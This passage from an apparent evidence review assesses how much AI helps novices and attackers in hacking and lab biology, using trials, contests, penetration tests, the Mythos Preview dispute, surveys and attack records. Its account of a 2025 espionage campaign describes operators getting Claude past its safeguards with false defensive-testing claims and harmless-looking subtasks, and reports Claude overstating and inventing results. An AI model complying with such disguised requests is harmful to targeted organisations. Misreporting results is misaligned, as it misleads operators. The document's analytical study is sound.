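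A trial outside computing ran into similar difficulties, and its results are public in much more detail. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Unlike RAND's participants, the AI group used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

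Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helped, hurt or made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the control group's or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the rates they saw were far lower. At those lower rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They acknowledge that it was too small.

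Counting partial progress recovered some of the lost information. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the control group got that far. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect but perhaps a modest one. RAND's finding about early steps is similar, and the pattern is more believable because it appeared in two trials in different fields.

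How long the result will hold depends on why people failed, because a better model could correct bad advice but not poor manual skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so their success rate at the manual work could have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

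Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect trials with newer models to show more uplift, although people will still have to do the laboratory work. In hacking, however, an agent can both give advice and carry it out.

### The April 2026 retest

RAND soon gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot.

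The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with unresponsive programs. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks, even without security expertise.

That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The retest had no control group, no random assignment and no novices. It measured the agent's performance, as a benchmark does, rather than how much the agent helped a person. A beginner might not know what to ask for, might give up after a refusal, or might not notice that a program had frozen. None of these obstacles looks large, but RAND's first trial showed that people can fail to get help that a model is able to provide.

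The original trial supplies part of the missing comparison, since almost nobody in it completed the harder chains without AI. If novices using the agent could achieve even half of its performance, their uplift would be very large. Researchers could test this with a small, inexpensive trial, because detecting a large effect takes few participants. With ten novices in each group, the trial would have a more than 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from zero to 60%.

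The retest is also flawed as a measurement because at least one run did not start from an untouched system. In that run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so it spent less time and money than the full job would require. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly cleaned up after a break-in.

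The challenges were also not especially hard by 2026 standards. AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of only 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens. RAND's challenges also had no active defenders. The retest supports the claim that beginners can, or soon will, exploit many unpatched systems. It is weak evidence that they could take over a company with a competent security team, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, who may also be improving with the help of AI.

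### Chatbots, agents and the people who use them

RAND's retest used newer models than its first trial and an agent in place of the chatbots, so the two studies cannot show how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models as agents or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 competitors who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour university hacking contest, and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams, and its model use cost $96.32. The competitors often limited what their assistant could achieve. Novices wrote vague prompts, left out necessary details and repeated the same request in the hope of a better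 answer. Autonomous agents avoid many of these problems because they direct themselves.

Results still depended on the model. Tang and colleagues tried four agent designs with three Claude models, and all the designs did similarly badly with the weaker models. An agent removes a human bottleneck, but that helps little if the model cannot solve the problem. The comparison between people and agents is rough because the study was not a randomised trial, and the competitors could choose among several models while the agents used only Claude.

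Skilled competitors wrote better prompts and got better results from the assistant, which complicates the idea that beginners gain most. But some people who knew little about hacking and a lot about using AI achieved competitive scores. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but more for the same person after six months of learning. A trial's result could therefore depend on whether its "novices" are new to hacking, to AI or to both. Agents may make this distinction less important by requiring less of their users.

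### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, has a much larger set of results. In its November 2025 NeuroGrid contest, teams had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges and could enter either with people directing AI agents or with people only. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 87 of the 120 active AI teams (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 active human teams (46%).

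The company's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. It calculated the ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. For example, if AI teams solved an easy challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, while the rates on a hard one were 5% and 1%, the ratios would be 2 and 5, which average 3.5. Yet AI teams would solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges overall. By another of the company's measures, AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams 16%, so AI teams solved about 1.7 times as many.

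The larger problem is that the teams chose their own category. People who connect an AI agent to a contest platform may be more skilled or more committed than those who do not. More than half of the active human teams solved nothing, which suggests that many were not seriously competing. Hack The Box's next contest shows how strong this selection can be. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026, but warns that this does not prove that the agents caused the success. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought agents were the ones who least needed help.

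Among the top 5% of NeuroGrid teams, the AI advantage in solve rate shrank to 1.69 times. This agrees with RAND's tentative evidence that weaker participants gain more, but a simpler explanation may be that strong human teams already solve many of the challenges, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, which shows that the agents of November 2025 had not made the best people obsolete. But comparing the winners favours the human teams, because there were 958 of them and only 120 AI teams, and a larger field is more likely to contain an exceptional team.

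Even the speed results are uncertain. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all the teams that solved a challenge, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Both report that the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human teams. NeuroGrid is a useful record of what skilled teams were doing with agents in late 2025, but it provides a weaker estimate of uplift than RAND's trial. It had far more participants, which reduces the effect of luck but not of self-selection.

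### How quickly the results age

RAND's trial was already out of date when RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. The last sessions took place in January, and the newest models participants used dated from August 2025. The retest had used models available in April.

Speeding up the trials would help only partly. METR (2026) puts the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million and says that a trial on that scale needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. Hacking trials should be cheaper because they don't require laboratory work, but each one still needs new participants. Testers can run a new model on old challenges almost immediately, as RAND did for less than $20 in model use.

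Models can also change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, while preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. In the biology trial, the AI group received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, late in the eight weeks. An update that reaches the whole AI group at once does not make the comparison with the control group unfair, but the result then describes a mixture of models, and no later user will have that exact mixture.

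People change too, as they learn what to ask for and when to distrust an answer. One interviewee complained that studies confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know about later use, but a one-day trial can only measure current use. Developers could learn more about later use by releasing a model to some users before others and comparing the two groups over months, as another interviewee recommended.

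Newer studies have not filled the gap. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) uses "help" to mean what agents achieve on their own, not an improvement in what people can do. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) compares people with and without AI, but on fixing flaws rather than attacking. Each participant repairs two flawed programs by hand and two with a model's help, so everyone serves as their own comparison. Different people get the AI for different programs, a balance that Meta's test lacked.

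Some of a trial's findings stay useful longer than its estimate of uplift. How far novices get without AI should change slowly, as long as the control group doesn't use it. RAND's figures for its control group made the agent's success in April much easier to interpret. The finding that chatbots gave little help with difficult attacks in 2025 still holds for that year and is useful for explaining its attack records, but it is now weak evidence about the present threat. By the time *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on the Astra models in December, the AI that RAND's participants had used was more than a year behind the best AI an attacker might use.

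## What security professionals find and say

Puzzles, cyber ranges and trials all use targets built for testing. Security professionals can supply evidence from real systems, but news coverage often mixes their measurements with their recollections and opinions. A count of the flaws an AI agent found on a real network is a measurement, a tester's account of how much the agent helped last month is a recollection, and the tester's view of how worried governments should be is an opinion.

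### Agents against penetration testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents against ten professionals on the live computer science network of a large university. The network had about 8,000 machines, and its flaws were real. Everyone received a student's account and a standard machine to work from. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

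The researchers ran six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns tasks to other models, up to eight at once in this test, while a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers tested two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mix of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Every valid finding earned points for technical difficulty, plus between one and eight points for severity.

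| Place (of 15) | Participant | Score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

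The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one got stuck at an early stage.

The mixed-model version's second place does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. The ranking could still be due to luck, because the researchers compared a single run with ten people on one network. They acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests.

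The agents' false reports are a clearer weakness. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were wrong. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports, but a client would have to pay someone to check them.

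The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, is for the GPT-5 version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. At those rates, over ten hours of work, each valid finding cost roughly $30 for the cheaper version, $66 for the second-place version and $87 for the average professional. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched every agent throughout and could stop it, and of the university IT employee who monitored the network.

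ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because reaching it required using a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals could, because their browsers wouldn't load the server's page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising what to look for than carrying out the attack, and a skilled person could tell it what to look for.

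The study also allows a rare comparison between benchmark scores and results on a real network. On the Cybench puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 53.2 and CyAgent with GPT-5 scored 19.4. CyAgent did better with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, but slightly worse on the network. The puzzle scores were therefore a very poor guide to how these systems ranked on a real target. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes the practical danger that organisations may adopt agents that do well in controlled tests but fail unnoticed on realistic targets, or may discard capable agents that happen to score badly.

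Like the ranges, the university network lacked a normal defence. Its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. More time might have favoured the best professionals, who were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a flaw after finding it. The researchers designed both the leading agent and the scoring formula, and OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift. The raw counts support a more modest claim than the ranking does, namely that in 2025 an agent could find about as many real flaws in a working day as a good professional, with more mistakes. The agent's models are now more than a year old.

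### Searching government code

Much of the professional evidence from 2026 is about reading source code, which is different from breaking into a running network. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan the government's public code. They identified 407 weaknesses. The worst could have let an outsider get past a login, reach private data or run their own code. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

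The total is hard to interpret because it includes weaknesses that staff already understood and had contained, and because the case study gives no false-positive rate, staff hours or comparison with what the same people would have found without AI. Staff time was probably a large part of the full cost. In one team, six AI agents examined each finding in turn and challenged one another's work, and then a person checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the models the results as leads.

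The organisers concluded that how teams structured the work mattered more than which model they used. The university test only partly supports this conclusion. Moving GPT-5 from CyAgent to ARTEMIS raised its score from 19.4 to 53.2, but keeping ARTEMIS and replacing GPT-5 with a mixture of models raised the score further, to 95.2.

Attackers can also read public code, so they could use the ability the trial measured. The trial did not test whether anyone could use a flaw in the code to take control of a defended system. Most companies keep their own code private, and the government plans to extend the work to closed code.

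### What practitioners report about their own work

Surveys reach many more people than live tests, but they record what people say about their work, not the work itself. The SANS Institute (2026) asked its 536 practitioners about offensive and defensive uses of AI, and 61% said they used it in red team work, up from 33% in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 78% were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from half the year before, but only 27% described their deployment as mature.

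The 63% who reported significant shortcomings were describing defensive tools, so the figure doesn't measure how well AI attacks. It rose from 45% in 2025, but use of the tools rose too, so the increase doesn't necessarily show growing disappointment. If only users reported shortcomings, the share of users reporting them fell from roughly 90% in 2025 to 81% in 2026.

The 61% figure may also cover very different activities, from tidying up a report's prose to running an autonomous agent on a client's network. CREST, a body that accredits security testing firms, found that 47% of organisations used AI to write reports and 44% used it for scanning, but only 9% used autonomous agents to carry out tests. CREST's respondents also complained of variable quality, false confidence and the work of checking results.

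Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing software, surveyed practitioners in June 2026. According to ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time*, about 90% of the people who had let AI look for flaws had to do a lot of checking by hand on some of what it reported. The share that needed such checking was between 5% and 25% for just over 60% of these users and more than a quarter for another 27%, so for most of them, most of what the AI found did not need heavy checking. *AI pentesting in 2026* reports that all 158 respondents already used AI tools in their work. The survey therefore left out people who had tried the tools and given up, as well as those who had never seen a reason to try them.

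Companies that sell security testing produce many of these surveys, and the results tend to suit their products. Cobalt sells penetration testing with human testers. According to OODA Loop's *AI Decline?*, Cobalt's 2026 report found that the share of organisations willing to rely on AI-powered testing had fallen from 29% to 9% in a year. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, Cobalt's security chief warns that unguided AI produces even more false positives than existing scanners. Synack, which sells an AI agent that performs penetration tests, with people validating the results, reports in *The New Standard* that 87% of organisations have high or complete trust in such agents.

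These findings barely conflict. Cobalt asked about relying on AI alone, while Synack asked about trusting AI to do the job, and each company asked a question whose answer helps sell its service. Customers of both companies mostly want a person to check the results.

The organizations behind the SANS survey have commercial interests on both sides. Its 14 sponsors include Google, Microsoft and XBOW, which sells autonomous penetration testing, and all of them benefit if buyers believe that everyone is adopting AI. SANS sells training, so it benefits if buyers believe that the tools need skilled people. Matt Bromiley, who wrote up the results in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), teaches for SANS and works at Prophet Security. Another SANS teacher, Sims, argues sensibly in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* that an AI's finding is only a lead until a tester has reproduced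 it and shown its effect, but he also advertises his course at the end. These interests don't make the survey's answers false, but answers that go against them deserve more weight. Most practitioners in the SANS survey reported serious faults in AI even though AI vendors paid for the survey, which makes it more believable on that point than Cobalt's survey.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

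Professionals disagreed most publicly over one model, Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic researchers announced that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic colleagues with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

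Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some withheld documents, which will let anyone confirm later that a document existed in April, but not that the flaw it describes mattered. Critics had complained of a similar lack of detail in Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign run largely by AI.

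Bruce Schneier's reply of 13 April was more alarmed than the coverage of it suggested. Security Point Break presented him as arguing that the results might overstate how close AI was to real attacks. In the post, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier complains that reporters repeated Anthropic's talking points, but he also writes that the new models turn flaws into working exploits without human help. He thinks the people who are panicking are right about the problem and that only the timing is uncertain.

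He disputed that Mythos Preview was special. He wrote that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. He added that finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it, which gives defenders an advantage for now. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Aisle's result more narrowly: small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising them would be far easier if somebody had already picked out the right passage of code.

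In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing the details. The second objection is fair, but it weakens the first, because without those details he could not know that Mythos was no better.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence three days later and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch also traced some of the disagreement to different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early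 version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free model use for the search, and anyone who searches much harder will find more, even with the same tools. To measure how much of the increase came from the model itself, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

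Two projects came fairly close to such a comparison, and their results conflict. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, had already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then reported five flaws, one of which proved to be a real but minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and earlier scanners may have left little to find in curl. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities might lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

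Anthropic's claims about severity have weakened as more people have checked them. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with the software maintainers' own.

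| Date | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors hired by Anthropic (198 reports) | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases |
| May | Mostly six independent security firms (1,752 reports rated high or critical) | 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical |
| September | The software's maintainers | Rated 51.3% high or critical, where the model had rated 91.5% that way |

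The samples differ, and maintainers may prefer to think that flaws in their own software are minor. Even so, the model probably overrates severity, and the April figure was a poor guide to later results.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings were real, because the company's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This comparison is misleading, since withdrawing a report is quicker than fixing a flaw. Withdrawals made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, about the same as Anthropic's own error rate. That share could still rise, because maintainers had not yet confirmed a fix for 2,096 reported findings. Garrity's stronger complaint is that Anthropic's records are inconsistent, since its dashboard counted 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities,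 but anyone can compare the two counts.

Schneier found it "weird" that so few of the flaws had been patched. By May, developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that most reports were still recent and that volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed, with some asking it to slow down. This fits what other practitioners described. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a researcher with early access to the model said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was confirming and fixing them without breaking anything. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also emphasised how much early users still had to direct the models and check their output.

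Several people quoted in the Insurance Journal article accepted that the model was capable but doubted its consequences. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's effects in practice. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, said that most threats still did not rely on AI at all. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, which was one of Anthropic's partners, was more positive about the model's usefulness to defenders. None of these opinions contradicts Epoch's index, because it measures capability rather than harm.

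The argument over whether Mythos Preview was unique did not last long. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities away from malicious users. On Epoch's central estimate, the ordinary trend would have reached the model's level by November.

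### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

The best test of self-report comes from programming. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none.

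The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning had also predicted reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

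This result comes from tools that are now long out of date, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took about 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

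METR (2026) considers even these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks where AI would have saved the most time were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse. It believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but cannot say by how much, so nobody can tell whether developers still overestimate the benefit.

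In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. People can save a lot of time on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an elaborate chart, without producing much more of value. Seven respondents gave estimates of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so keen AI users may be overrepresented.

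Participants in the 2025 trial were too optimistic about AI, so the trial is no evidence that security professionals who doubt AI's effect are wrong. If security professionals share that bias, their reports that AI has made them much more productive need discounting. But the trial involved 16 programmers judging their own speed, so it cannot show which way defenders will err when judging how much AI has helped attackers.

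Counts are easier to report accurately than estimates of how much difference AI made. A company that says it found ten times as many bugs can count them, and a tester can keep a tally of false alarms. But a developer who claims to be 20% faster with AI has to guess how long the same job would have taken without it. Claims about AI's effect on attacks require a similar guess, and the people making them know much less about the attackers' work than developers know about their own. They also seldom find out whether they were right, and intuition rarely becomes reliable without such feedback.

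In the SANS survey, 78% of organisations reported AI-enabled attacks during the past year, but only 45% said the attacks were confirmed, and the other 33% suspected them. Bromiley described a suspected case of his own to Help Net Security. An intruder had gone from exploring a network to spreading through it within minutes, using scripts with the tidy comments typical of AI-written code. His team had observed the speed but had no proof that an AI wrote the scripts. A lack of such comments doesn't rule AI out either, since an attacker can delete them or use AI for work that leaves no trace in the victim's network.

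## Evidence from real attacks

Attack records are the only evidence of harm that has already happened. But attackers don't announce that they used AI, so investigators have to infer it from the parts of the attack they can see.

### How AI use comes to light

An AI company can read what its customers type, so it may see an attacker ask for help step by step, but it often learns little about what happened to the victim. It can't see attackers who use a rival's model or run an open-weight model on their own machines. It can also misidentify an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid model. The requests seemed to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

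Incident responders see attacks from the victim's network. In May 2026, analysts at the security company Sophos found a rogue device on a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents on the device were writing malware and testing it against security products. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents cut weeks of work to days, and their operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos could prove the use of AI only because the attacker had left the whole setup on a machine it could examine. AI use often leaves no trace in the data that security software records, so Sophos believes that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove.

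Malware analysts, who take apart the attacker's programs, can prove AI use if a program contacts a model while it runs. One called LameHug did this to get commands suited to each infected computer. Analysts have much less evidence if AI only helped to write the program. Sophos saw no sign that the finished malware from the workshop had AI built into it, so an analyst who received only those files could easily have missed that a dozen AI agents had helped make them.

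Breach notifications cover far more cases because some countries require companies to report stolen personal data. They are useful for counting victims, but Japan's published figures, for example, do not include whether the attacker used AI. Notifications also leave out breaches that nobody notices.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's requests to Claude against a standard catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

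Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% developed malware with it and 65% used it to disguise malicious files or code, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk. The share they rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which they took as a sign that AI was helping attackers do more sophisticated work.

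Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because Anthropic had enough detail to classify their activity. The accounts are therefore not a random sample of attackers, or even of the accounts Anthropic banned, and attackers who escaped notice or left few traces are missing. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. It measures how worrying the misuse is rather than whether an attack worked, so an account can score highly without a known victim.

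A rising share of riskier accounts also doesn't show that their number grew. Suppose 521 of the accounts came from the first half of the year and 311 from the second. With the more precise shares of 33.5% and 56.1%, each half would contain about 175 riskier accounts, and the share would have risen only because there were fewer low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also saw requests shift from preparing attacks towards working inside networks, but better detection of that work would produce the same shift.

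The analysis is better evidence of what attackers wanted from AI than of how many attackers there were. Most of the attackers Anthropic caught in 2025 wanted help with programming, which fits the sceptics' view of AI as a faster way to do ordinary criminal work.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In a very different case, Anthropic detected a spying operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and told the model they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude.

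Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this on the number, pattern and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but it published no formula. The percentage depends on how work is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. By time alone, the human share was between 1% and 14%. But a person had also chosen the target, and a measure that gave more weight to important decisions would give people a larger share. The 80–90% estimate also doesn't measure uplift, because a skilled team without AI would have automated part of the work with ordinary scripts.

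Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful break-ins. Particle.news' *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage* puts the number at four, or about 13% of the targets. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. The low success rate is still not very reassuring, because each attempt takes so little of a person's time.

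Practitioners quickly objected. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users met refusals and flattery. But he had misread the figure, which was Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the work, not of how often Claude complied. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at Sophos, thought the attackers had used existing tools but had an AI agent operate them instead of a person. He said defenders therefore faced nothing new but had much less time to react. His view is compatible with Anthropic's account, which also stressed that the tools were ordinary.

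The complaint that outsiders could not check the story was harder to answer, because Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses or fingerprints of their files, which other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Particle.news reported that experts were pressing the company for them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing.

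More information came out in 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. They said it stood out because its software let Claude link the techniques into a whole attack. MITRE added the campaign to its catalogue and described the group as having a "likely China nexus". But nearly every detail in MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* cites the same reference, so the entry adds little independent support.

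In July 2026, Sophos still considered the 2025 case an anomaly. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group that had targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks were. But this time it published indicators for several of the groups, and Microsoft had separately described one group's method of theft in July. The newer cases make the 2025 account more believable, but they don't confirm the 80–90% figure or the link to Beijing.

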